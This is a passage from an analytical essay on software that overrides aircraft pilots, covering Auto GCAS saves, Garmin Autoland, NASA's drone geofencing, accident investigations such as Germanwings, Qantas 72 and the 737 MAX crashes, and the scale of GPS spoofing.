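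A recovery over the Pacific in March 2021 gives a rough check on the formula. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, an F-22 pilot flew into a dive while searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight. The software took control at 4,520 feet above the water, with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed around 800 mph. The jet descended to 1,730 feet, losing about 850 m. The formula gives 840 m for a 5 g pull. The close agreement is partly luck, because the speed is a round number and the F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g.

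Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the recovery. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35's system prompts the pilot to act first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. Lockheed Martin notes that the system has a pilot override. Its designers could include one because an unconscious pilot won't use it and a conscious pilot has good reason not to interrupt a recovery that is working.

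The F-22 version is the closest of these systems to a soft wall. On the F-16 and F-35, the height at which the software acts changes with the terrain. On the F-22, the pilot sets a minimum altitude in advance, and the software treats it as a floor. Lockheed Martin calls this a "line in the sky". Like the edge of a no-fly zone, the line exists only in software, with no ground at that height. But the pilot chooses where to put it, and does so for their own protection.

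### Counting the saves

The latest official total is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still gave those figures. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, so with the three pilots in the single-seat F-22s, the total is 16 people. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the system's developers, gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

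Two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in separate flights in 2020, one at 15,800 feet and the other at 17,000 feet. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the software began to pull the jet up at about 2,600 feet above the ground in the first case and 4,000 feet in the second. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have been too late on their own. According to The Aviationist, a pilot who blacks out under g-forces is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. A jet descending at 150 m per second would fall about 4 km in those 27 seconds.

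The three F-22 cases are less certain. In December 2016 a disoriented pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico towards a floor set at 1,000 feet. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered without the software taking control. The Safety Center counted this as a save because it judged that, without the alert, the pilot would probably have gone through the floor or hit the water. A Defense Department safety office examined all three cases and accepted only one, over Alaska in June 2020, in which the jet had rolled past 90 degrees and was diving at about 600 mph. Lockheed Martin uses that office's count. The company could not run its usual analysis of the three incidents because too little data from the F-22's software was available.

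An electrical failure can disable Auto GCAS. An F-16 crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure that began 11 seconds after take-off. Within 30 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the failure had disabled several essential systems, including the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS. Investigators never found the cause. Auto GCAS might not have saved the jet even with power. However, a hijacker might try to disable a soft wall by deliberately cutting the power.

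In other crashes it is unclear whether a working system was on board. A member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, passed out in an F-16 and died in April 2018. In December 2020 another F-16 pilot became disoriented at night over Michigan while trying to fix a degraded GPS signal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* describes the jet hitting the ground at 600 knots with its nose straight down. Many older F-16s had no Auto GCAS at the time, and the Air Force did not expect to start installing it until early 2022.

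The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. The saves are consistent with that figure but can't confirm it. Even if the system worked in all 12 F-16 emergencies, a system that worked only 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of doing the same. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the equipped jets that crashed, not just the saves.

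### Why the software waits

The software rarely intervenes unnecessarily because it waits until the last instant. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, so software that acted at the first sign of danger would constantly interrupt them. A pilot who means to pull out of a dive will almost always start before a 5 g recovery is the only option left, so if the pilot hasn't started by then, something is probably wrong.

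For example, a pilot in the 30-degree dive at 250 m/s who plans an ordinary 3 g recovery needs about 430 m of height, while the software's 5 g pull needs 210 m. If the wings are already level and both recoveries have the same safety margin, the pilot would begin to recover almost two seconds before the software acted. That gap lets the software distinguish a planned dive from an accident without any information about the pilot's intentions.

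This gap is much smaller for an airliner if its backup turn uses 25 degrees of bank, because an ordinary turn uses the same bank. A pilot who planned to turn just short of a wall would start at about the same point as the software. A 45-degree backup turn would widen the gap. At 130 m/s, the pilot's ordinary turn needs 3.7 km and the software's steeper turn needs 1.7 km, so the software could act about 15 seconds later. Passengers would then feel a much sharper turn in the rare cases when it acted. A gradual wall would narrow the gap, because it begins to resist before the last turning point.

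The US Marine Corps and Navy have directly tested a related system for false interventions. The system, which is being added to their older F/A-18 Hornets, levels the wings, pulls up and returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports 32 flights to check its response to dives, 16 over desert and mountains to check for false activations, and another 16 by the two squadrons over seven weeks. The flights covered 177 test points. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the Navy considered the system ready for the fleet by April 2026.

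Sixteen flights are too few to reliably reveal software that misfires only occasionally, though they can reveal frequent misfires. Software that acted wrongly once in every 50 flights, on average, would still have almost a three in four chance of completing 16 without a mistake. A count of false interventions across a whole fleet in ordinary service would be much better evidence.

Pilots have welcomed this kind of automation more readily than soft walls. Aviation Week reports that pilots and safety advocates had long pushed the Navy to develop such a system for its newer Super Hornets and for the Growler, an electronic-warfare version of the same jet. Those aircraft already had terrain warnings, but the crew had to act on them. The Navy told Congress that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. As of September 2026, it was due to start installing the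 equipment (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

It is easy to see why fighter pilots support this software when airline pilots objected to Lee's plan. Fighter pilots have lost colleagues to this kind of crash, and the software protects the pilot. It also acts only as a last resort, and they can override it. Their support is therefore good evidence that pilots will accept a brief loss of control, but weak evidence that they would accept a permanent one to protect people on the ground.

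### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland goes further than Auto GCAS by completing the flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026), the system then chooses a suitable airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control, and lands.

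Autoland has much in common with the automatic landing in Boeing's patent for an uninterruptible autopilot, but a pilot who is fit to fly can take back control. A hijacker could do the same, so Autoland shows that engineers can automate the end of a flight in a small aircraft, but not that they can do so when someone in the cockpit resists.

US regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020, on a single-engine turboprop Piper. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models had it. Twin-engine jets were included for the first time that year. Nearly 250 of the aircraft with Autoland received it after delivery, including some Beechcraft King Airs, a design that has been in production for over 50 years.

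Those retrofits weaken the FAA study team's objection that converting older aircraft would be hugely expensive and often impractical. Garmin has since put an automatic pilot with full control of the flight into old King Airs, which are not fly-by-wire. Retrofitting an airliner would still cost far more. A system that uses motors to move the ordinary controls may also have to be weak enough for the pilot to overpower if it fails, whereas a soft wall would have to be stronger than the pilot.

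*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation of Autoland in a real emergency in more than six years. On 20 December 2025, a King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, air traffic controllers could not reach the pilots. The system activated itself, sent the control tower a message that it would land in 19 minutes, and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

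The pilots had stayed conscious. Chris Townsley, chief executive of the aircraft's operator, said that they had quickly put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*. They were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The landing was a real success for the system, but an easier test than the one it was built for, because two capable pilots were watching. It is also an unusual example of pilots choosing not to take back control when they could have.

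The trigger is the hardest part to design in a system that takes over when the pilot is inactive. Inactivity can mean that the pilot is unconscious or only that the aircraft is flying well on autopilot. The designers can choose a cautious setting because, after a false alarm, the pilot only has to take the controls back. In the system described in Boeing's patent, the same trigger would have committed everyone on board to an automatic landing.

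### Fences for drones

Drones are the only aircraft that widely use software to enforce no-fly zones. MathWorks' *NASA's new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas* describes a geofence that DJI, a Chinese drone maker, built into its drones. The geofence warned operators who approached a restricted area, then restricted the flight if they continued. It relied on the drone's own GPS and autopilot, so it failed if either of them did.

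NASA designed Safeguard to remove that dependence. It is a small, separate unit attached to the drone, and it uses two boundaries around each zone. When the drone crosses the outer boundary, Safeguard signals the operator or the autopilot to correct the drone's course. If the drone also crosses the inner boundary, Safeguard disables the drone and forces it down. The unit works independently of the autopilot, does not rely on GPS alone, and can also enforce an altitude limit.

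NASA's engineers used mathematical proofs, known as formal methods, to verify the software that checks whether a boundary is valid and detects when the drone is near it. They also ran many randomised simulations. This approach is practical because the safety unit is small and separate, so the engineers don't have to verify the far more complicated autopilot. A soft wall could also use a separate monitor, but it would still have to fly the aircraft afterwards, so much more of its software would need to be verified in the same way.

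The inner boundary has to be some distance outside the no-fly zone, just as an airliner has to start turning before it reaches the wall. If Safeguard cut the motors of a drone flying at 20 m/s and 100 m up, the drone would fall for about four and a half seconds and travel up to 90 m forward before it hit the ground. The designer needs to leave at least that much room, plus an allowance for wind.

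Safeguard is simpler than a soft wall because nobody is on board the drone. Its last resort is to bring the aircraft down, and losing a drone to keep it away from an airport is usually acceptable, provided that nobody is underneath. Lee was willing to make the same choice in the extreme case for an airliner with passengers aboard. NASA had demonstrated Safeguard, but drones were not required to carry it, so its tests are little evidence of how well it would work in public use.

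Unlike the other systems, drone fences restrict some people who want to get past them, such as operators who have flown drugs and phones into prisons. They can buy or build a drone without a fence, or take a fenced one apart at home with plenty of time and tools. A hijacker has minutes in an unfamiliar cockpit and can't replace the flight computers, so an airliner is better protected against tampering during the flight. An airline mechanic with bad intentions, however, would have some of the same advantages as a drone owner.

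### Pilots who wanted to live

Almost everyone these systems have rescued wanted the outcome the software was built to produce. An unconscious F-16 pilot does not fight the recovery, and the two pilots over Colorado let the system land their aircraft. These cases support the technical half of Lee's proposal by showing that software on aircraft in everyday use can predict danger from a stored map, take control in time and give it back.

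The service record contains almost no cases of the software resisting a pilot determined to defeat it. The envelope limits on the Germanwings Airbus A320 could not stop its co-pilot from crashing it, because an aircraft can descend into a mountain without leaving its flight envelope. Auto GCAS would presumably have reacted to such a descent, but he could have overridden it and continued. The VISTA flights remain better evidence of whether software can restrain a determined pilot than all the years of service, even though the pilot in those flights was only acting the part.

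The overrides also make these systems look safer than their software is. When Autoland or Auto GCAS acts wrongly and the pilot corrects it within seconds, there is no accident and perhaps no report. The same mistake in a system without an override could end in a crash. Using this record to estimate how often a soft wall would kill an honest crew would first require finding out how often pilots had switched the existing systems off, and why.

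## What accident investigations show about pilots and machines

Investigators can often use an airliner's crash-survivable recorders to reconstruct, second by second, what the pilots commanded and how the computers responded. Their reports cover two situations that are rare in ordinary service, a pilot using a working aircraft to kill and software working against pilots who are right. None of these aircraft had a soft wall, so any claim about what one would have done must be inferred from where the aircraft was and what the crew could still do.

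### A working aircraft behind a locked door

The Germanwings crash of March 2015 had no mechanical cause. *Final Report* (2016), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what happened. The Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Less than half a minute after the door closed behind him, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value the aircraft accepts. The engines slowed to idle and the autopilot flew the aircraft down.

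The co-pilot then raised the target speed in steps to the maximum. He did not answer the controllers, the cabin interphone or the people knocking on the door. In the last two minutes the recorder picked up violent blows on the door. The autopilot was still on when the aircraft hit the mountain, just over ten minutes after the descent began.

The captain could have stopped the descent with a few hand movements, but he was locked out of the cockpit. Governments had demanded doors of this kind after 2001, and the door was designed to resist the kind of force he was using.

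A soft wall around cities would not have prevented this crash, because no city was involved. A wall that treated terrain as forbidden might have saved everyone, but it would probably have had to act before the ground-proximity alarm, which sounded 25 seconds before impact. The aircraft's indicated speed was about 345 knots, or 177 m/s. If that was also its speed over the ground (the true figure was probably higher), it covered 4.4 km in those 25 seconds. A turn at 25 degrees of bank needs 6.9 km to avoid a mountain directly ahead, while a turn at 45 degrees needs 3.2 km and might just have worked.

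A terrain wall also has to let aircraft land. On a normal approach at 75 m/s, an aircraft 50 m up is about 13 seconds from the ground. In 1982 the captain of a Japan Airlines DC-8, who had schizophrenia, pushed the nose down at about that height and crashed into the sea 510 m short of the runway. Software that allowed ordinary landings would have had only a few seconds to recognise that this descent was abnormal.

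The BEA made eleven recommendations after the Germanwings crash, on subjects such as psychiatric assessment, medical confidentiality and the income pilots lose when they become unfit to fly. None would have taken control away from pilots. Several doctors had treated the co-pilot in the months before the crash. Two weeks before it, one had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the authorities.

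### Where these pilots crashed

The investigators also searched accident databases back to 1980 for flights on which a crew member had crashed the aircraft deliberately, might have done so, or had endangered the flight because of a mental disorder. They found 12 before the Germanwings crash, seven of them fatal.

| Year | Operator | Deaths | Who else could reach the controls | Where the aircraft came down |
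|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Japan Airlines | 24 | The co-pilot, who could not raise the nose | The sea, just short of the runway |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc | 44 | The co-pilot, who could not counter the captain | Land in Morocco |
| 1997 | SilkAir | 104 | Unclear | A river in Indonesia |
| 1999 | Air Botswana | 1 | Nobody | Gaborone airport |
| 1999 | EgyptAir | 217 | The captain, after he returned to the cockpit | The Atlantic |
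| 2001 | Galaxy Air Cargo | 2 | The other pilot | A volcano in Alaska |
| 2013 | LAM | 33 | Nobody, because the captain was alone in the cockpit | Land in Namibia |

Tests found cocaine in the body of the Galaxy captain, but nothing in the list's entry suggests that he meant to crash. The SilkAir investigation never established a cause. The search left out terrorist attacks, which were Lee's main concern.

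Even so, the crash locations count against a soft wall as a remedy for suicidal pilots. None of these aircraft seems to have crashed anywhere that officials would have made a no-fly zone. The Air Botswana pilot hit an airport, where there were people and buildings, but a no-fly zone around an airport would close it. A suicidal pilot can crash almost anywhere. The case for a soft wall around cities therefore still depends on the threat from people who want to kill others on the ground, and eight crashes by disturbed or suspect pilots are little evidence of how common such people are.

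The simplest remedy after Germanwings was to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, which European regulators recommended within three days of the crash. A second person can open the door and call for help. But on the Royal Air Maroc and Japan Airlines flights in the table, a trained pilot was sitting at the other controls and still could not overcome the captain.

### One recording and two explanations

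EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767, crashed about half an hour after leaving New York. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated at Egypt's request. It concluded in *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) that the relief first officer's commands had caused the crash, but it could not establish why he gave them. It published Egypt's rebuttal in the same volume. Learmount wrote in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the two sides agreed only on the path the aircraft had flown.

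The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit at 33,000 feet after the captain went to the toilet. About a minute and a half later, the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds later, the throttles moved to idle and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved sharply nose-down. The captain returned about 12 seconds into the dive and repeatedly asked what was happening. The aircraft was soon falling at up to 39,000 feet a minute.

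The aircraft began to recover, then the two halves of its elevator moved in opposite directions. Someone cut the fuel to both engines. The captain's last recorded words were "Pull with me." The aircraft climbed back to about 25,000 feet before falling again, into the sea.

The NTSB argued that the order of events pointed to the relief first officer. The throttles moved before the nose went down. They moved more than twice as fast as the automatic throttle could have moved them, and further back than it could have set them. The relief first officer did not call for help or sound surprised. In a simulator, pilots recovered from each of the four elevator failures that the investigators examined in depth.

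The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority replied that investigators had found sheared rivets in the elevator linkage and unexplained damage inside one of the actuators that move the elevators. American regulators later issued two orders about such rivets on other 767s. The aircraft had reached 0.99 times the speed of sound, but Boeing had no validated data above 0.91, so the simulator results at that speed were extrapolations. The Egyptians added that a pilot who wanted to crash would have increased power, and that nobody had shown a motive. According to Learmount, the Egyptian team proposed a double actuator failure but called it only a plausible cause that it could not confirm.

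The American account explains more of the recording. The changes to the autopilot, throttles and fuel levers suggest that a person was operating them, and cutting the fuel made recovery much harder. But the Egyptian objection to the simulator tests is fair, and a finding of deliberate action is open to doubt when no motive is known. Both sides also had interests to protect, since the aircraft was American-built and the airline was Egyptian.

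A soft wall would probably have done nothing, whichever account is correct, because there was no city below and software can't steer with a jammed elevator.

The crash is still relevant to how engineers would have to build a soft wall. On the 767, each pilot's control column can move its own half of the elevator if the two pilots apply enough opposing force. The NTSB believed this had happened, with the captain pulling and the first officer pushing. Their commands worked against each other, much as the pilot's and the software's do when blending reaches equal shares. Nobody could check this directly because the flight recorder stored the positions of the elevators but not the movement of the columns or the force on them. An aircraft with a soft wall would need to record the pilot's command, the software's command and the share each one had. Otherwise, investigators could face the same argument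 over whether a person or a machine had caused a crash.

Both recorders lost power and stopped about 15 seconds after the fuel levers moved, because the engines that drove the generators had shut down. Flight controls normally have better backup power than recorders. A soft wall with no off switch would need similar backup power, or a pilot could disable it by shutting down the engines.

### When a protection acts on false data

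In October 2008, the pilots of Qantas Flight 72 were right when the aircraft's software was wrong. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes what happened.

One of the three units that supply air data to the flight computers began to send brief false values, or spikes, including some for angle of attack. The other two units worked normally. Two minutes later the computers responded to the spikes by pushing the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

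The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet altogether. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the computers pitched the nose down again, less violently.

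The computers compared all three units, which should have prevented this. If the first or second unit strayed too far from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well, but a false value could get through if another spike came just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the design in the early 1990s without finding this flaw. The spikes probably arose when a processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, a fault that nobody had foreseen.

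The crew could not have prevented the first dive, because nothing on their displays had warned them of a flight control problem, but they limited the harm afterwards. The captain stopped trusting his own display, flew by the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive, with false stall and overspeed warnings sounding most of the way. After the second dive, the computers had also dropped some of their protections, which gave him more direct control.

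This was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB classed it as hazardous but not catastrophic, because a worse outcome was very unlikely, and found that the rate met the certification rules for that class. The rules are stricter for a fault that could destroy an aircraft. A soft wall that misfired once in 28 million hours would do so about 36 times as often as the target of once in a billion hours. With two-hour flights, that is about seven misfires per 100 million flights, so more than about a third of the misfires would have to be fatal to exceed the break-even rate of 2.6 worked out earlier. One event is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a protection can fail very rarely and still not be reliable enough for a soft wall.

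A wall's mistakes would also differ from the Qantas failure. A false turn at 25 degrees of bank would not throw anyone against the ceiling, but it could last much longer. The Qantas command lasted less than two seconds, while a backup turn takes a minute or more. At 130 m/s, a false turn of only 20 seconds would swing an airliner 40 degrees off course and move it nearly 900 m to one side. That would be harmless over the ocean, but it could be fatal on an approach beside a hill or a parallel runway, and the crew would have no way to stop the turn.

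Airbus later redesigned the software, so this fault should not recur. Engineers developed the fix by studying one flight that landed safely. If a soft wall malfunctioned and destroyed the aircraft, they would have to identify the fault from the wreckage.

### One sensor and a switch

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software with the modest purpose of improving the aircraft's handling when a pilot was flying by hand at a high angle of attack with the flaps up. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the same surface, so that the nose stays steady without constant pressure on the controls.

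Indonesia's safety committee, KNKT, traced the events behind the first 737 MAX crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read 21 degrees off. Malaysiakini reported that a repair firm in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement, and that there were strong indications Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it during installation. The firm disputed US regulators' findings against it.

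That evening's flight to Jakarta had the same problem that would destroy the aircraft the next morning. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped this with the cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. According to The Independent, a third pilot travelling as a passenger on the flight deck helped them resolve the problem.

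After landing, the crew reported several faults but didn't mention the shaking column or the switches. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed mechanics to the right repair, but it didn't work on this aircraft. Lion Air flew the plane again with 189 people on board.

The column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway. When the flaps came fully up two minutes later, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps again and trimmed the nose back up. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so extending them disabled it for more than two and a half minutes. This was a second way to stop MCAS, though the crew apparently didn't know it. Then the flaps came up again, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of why.

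MCAS started again as soon as the flaps were retracted. Over the next four minutes it trimmed the nose down 17 times, about once every 16 seconds. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up with the switch on his control column. His corrections usually returned the stabiliser to within about one unit of its position at the start of the four minutes. The take-off setting had been 6.6 units.

Meanwhile the first officer was looking for a checklist. The displays showed disagreements in airspeed and altitude, so he worked through the one for unreliable airspeed, but the crew needed the one for a stabiliser that moves by itself. He was also answering air traffic controllers, who gave the crew a series of new headings. The captain asked an engineer travelling in the cabin to come and look at what was happening. Soon afterwards the captain handed the controls to the first officer, whose trim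 commands were too short to counter the stabiliser's movement, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

The KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included anything about MCAS, and that the system's design and certification were inadequate. The first crew survived partly because they had an extra pilot who did not have to fly, talk to controllers or read checklists. A safeguard that depends on pilots diagnosing a fault is weak when the fault itself produces so many misleading alarms.

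The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, also involved a false angle-of-attack reading. That crew did use the cut-out switches, but the switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand, and at high speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they lost control.

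The three flights are the best evidence in these reports for an off switch. On the flight to Jakarta, the switch probably saved everyone on board. The crew of the next flight never identified the problem that the switch would have solved. In Ethiopia, the crew used the switch to stop the fault but then could not trim the aircraft. The flights also show that a designer who gave a soft wall an off switch would have to make sure that pilots could recognise when the wall was acting and fly the aircraft without it.

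A crew that felt a soft wall's push near a city might not recognise it. They might start looking for a mechanical fault, as the Lion Air crew did, and lose the time they needed to turn away. The system should therefore give pilots an unmistakable message that names the zone and the direction out.

### What changed after the crashes

In 2019, Boeing described three limits on the new MCAS. It would act only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed. It would push the nose down only once in response to a false reading. And a pilot would always be able to overcome the push by pulling on the control column.

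Each change to MCAS gave authority back to the pilot, and each would be difficult to copy in a soft wall. A wall that acted only once would let a hijacker through on the second attempt, and a wall that pilots could overpower would not stop a murderous pilot. MCAS can shut off when its sensors disagree because the aircraft can do without it for the rest of the flight, but the same rule would let a saboteur disable a soft wall by tampering with a sensor.

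A soft wall could still adopt part of the lesson by comparing aircraft position data from several independent sources. That would reduce the chance of a false intervention without giving the pilot more authority.

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and about how it can fail. The law does not specify how much authority such systems may have, so a manufacturer could still propose a soft wall but would have to disclose how it could fail.

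### When the protections drop out

Air France Flight 447, an A330 like the Qantas aircraft, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The trouble again began with false air data, when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. This time the computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and removed the limits that normally prevent a stall. The blockage was brief and the aircraft could still fly, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wing stalled. The crew never understood what had happened and held the aircraft in the stall most of the way to the sea.

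The failure on Air France 447 began with a sensor, but the pilots' response to it caused the crash. A correct reading of the instruments could have saved the aircraft, and so could a stall limit that did not depend on the blocked tubes. The two A330 flights show the risks of both keeping protections on and shutting them off when sensor data is false. On Qantas 72 the protections stayed on and acted on the false data, while on Air France 447 they shut off just when the crew needed them.

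A soft wall would not have affected the outcome, because the aircraft was nowhere near a no-fly zone. A wall that switched itself off would also cause less trouble than the loss of stall protection, since an aircraft without a wall flies like any other. But it would be dangerous if the wall switched off halfway through a turn. Pilots flying at night in cloud would suddenly have to control an aircraft they had not banked themselves, while also dealing with a navigation failure. Software that had to give up control would do better to level the wings first and hand over with a clear warning.

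### The flights that leave no report

Comparing how many of these crashes pilots caused with how many software caused would mean very little, because the count leaves out failures that were corrected before they led to a crash.

Suppose that over some years software develops 1,000 dangerous faults and pilots correct 990 of them, while pilots make 100 dangerous errors and software corrects 60. The accident files would then record ten crashes that began with software and 40 that began with pilots. Pilots would look four times as dangerous, although they saved 990 flights. Preventing pilots from intervening because of that tally could turn hundreds of those saves into crashes. With other invented numbers, the tally could understate the software's contribution to safety just as badly.

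When pilots save an aircraft, the details can easily go unrecorded, as happened on Lion Air's flight to Jakarta. The crew dealt with the fault and landed, but left the most important facts out of their report. If the next crew had done the same and mechanics had then replaced the sensor, few people outside the airline might ever have heard of the flight. Investigators studied it only because the aircraft crashed the next day. The crash reports do not show how many other crews had stopped MCAS without recording it.

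Software faults can go unnoticed in the same way. The unit that sent false data on Qantas Flight 72 had the same failure on the same aircraft two years earlier, and a different unit had it on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Neither of these other failures is known to have changed the aircraft's path, and the pattern might have been missed if no one had been injured on Flight 72.

Incident databases include some of the missing cases. Nobody died in five of the 12 events the BEA found, and in four of those five the person in difficulty was a pilot. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the captain began to talk incoherently about religion and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When the captain left the cockpit, the first officer kept him out and brought in an off-duty captain. Passengers held the sick captain down while the other two pilots landed in Texas. The locked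 cockpit door helped to protect this flight, although the same kind of door kept the Germanwings captain from getting back to the controls of his.

Those five are only the cases serious enough for someone to report. They also don't show how often a colleague noticed before a flight that a pilot was unwell and persuaded him to stay at home. The BEA recommended routine analysis of in-flight incapacitation, which would begin to supply the missing figures for pilots who fall ill in the air.

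Counting how often pilots rescue an aircraft from its own systems requires data from ordinary flights. Airlines already record data on many of these, and trained observers can ride in the cockpit and note what the crew corrects. Someone then has to judge what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. This is easy when a pilot stops a dive, but much harder when a pilot reprogrammes a computer after noticing a wrong number.

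Counting rescues by software raises the same problem. When an Airbus limits a pilot's pull on the stick, the aircraft may fly on, and nobody can be sure that the pilot would have broken the wing. For a soft wall, engineers could make counting much easier by having the software record every intervention, along with the pilot's command and the path the aircraft would otherwise have taken. They could collect those records from a version with an off switch, or from one that only calculates what it would have done, before giving any version final authority over the pilot.

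## Records of false navigation data, and what they mean for a wall

Faults caused the false readings behind the Qantas and 737 MAX accidents, but people deliberately transmit most false satellite-navigation data, and airliners now receive it every day. This data is a bigger problem for a soft wall than for most systems in service, because the wall's software relies solely on satellite navigation to determine which side of the boundary the aircraft is on.

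GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns them out, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, altitude or time, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. The *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), published by OPSGROUP, a membership group for people in international flight operations, draws on the knowledge of some 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials. The workgroup traced almost all the spoofing to military units trying to confuse drones and missiles, and found no case in which anyone had targeted a civil aircraft. The records therefore show how airliners cope with signals meant for something else, and a signal designed to deceive a soft wall could be harder to deal with.

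### How often it happens

The present wave of spoofing began over northern Iraq in September 2023. It affected about 300 flights a day by January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. OPSGROUP reported 41,000 spoofed flights in the month to 15 August. About two thirds of those that analysts could locate were in the airspace of Cyprus, Israel and Egypt.

Growth since then has been uneven. Aircraft recorded 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). Reports of spoofing nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while reports of jamming rose by two thirds (IATA, 2026).

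Cases rose much faster in some regions. Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS* cites figures from SkAI Data Services, a company that maps interference. Cases in the Baltic rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. In the Persian Gulf, 99 flights reported spoofing in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after war with Iran broke out. In late November, the European Union's aviation regulator listed Ankara, the Emirates and Yangon as the worst-affected airspace of the previous week, based on aircraft broadcasts and reports (EASA, 2026).

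In April, Hunt (2026) reported in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that SkAI's founder put the worldwide total at around 900 affected flights a day. That is fewer than the 1,500 a day in August 2024, even though the newer figure appears to include jamming. Either spoofing has eased in some places or the counting method has changed.

The most useful figures for a soft wall come from monitors on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s. Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, reports that these aircraft made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, and that about 30% of the flights had a GPS problem. Of those, 72% lost the signal, 19% had a position error and 9% had the wrong date or time. About 17,000 flights, or one in 18 of all flights, therefore had a position error. Boeing's category includes errors in altitude, and these long-haul aircraft often cross the worst regions, so the share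 for all airliners is probably lower. In 12% of the position-error cases, the receiver had not recovered before landing.

Crews report only a small part of this. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, relayed an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. That would be about 820 incidents a day, close to SkAI's figure, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

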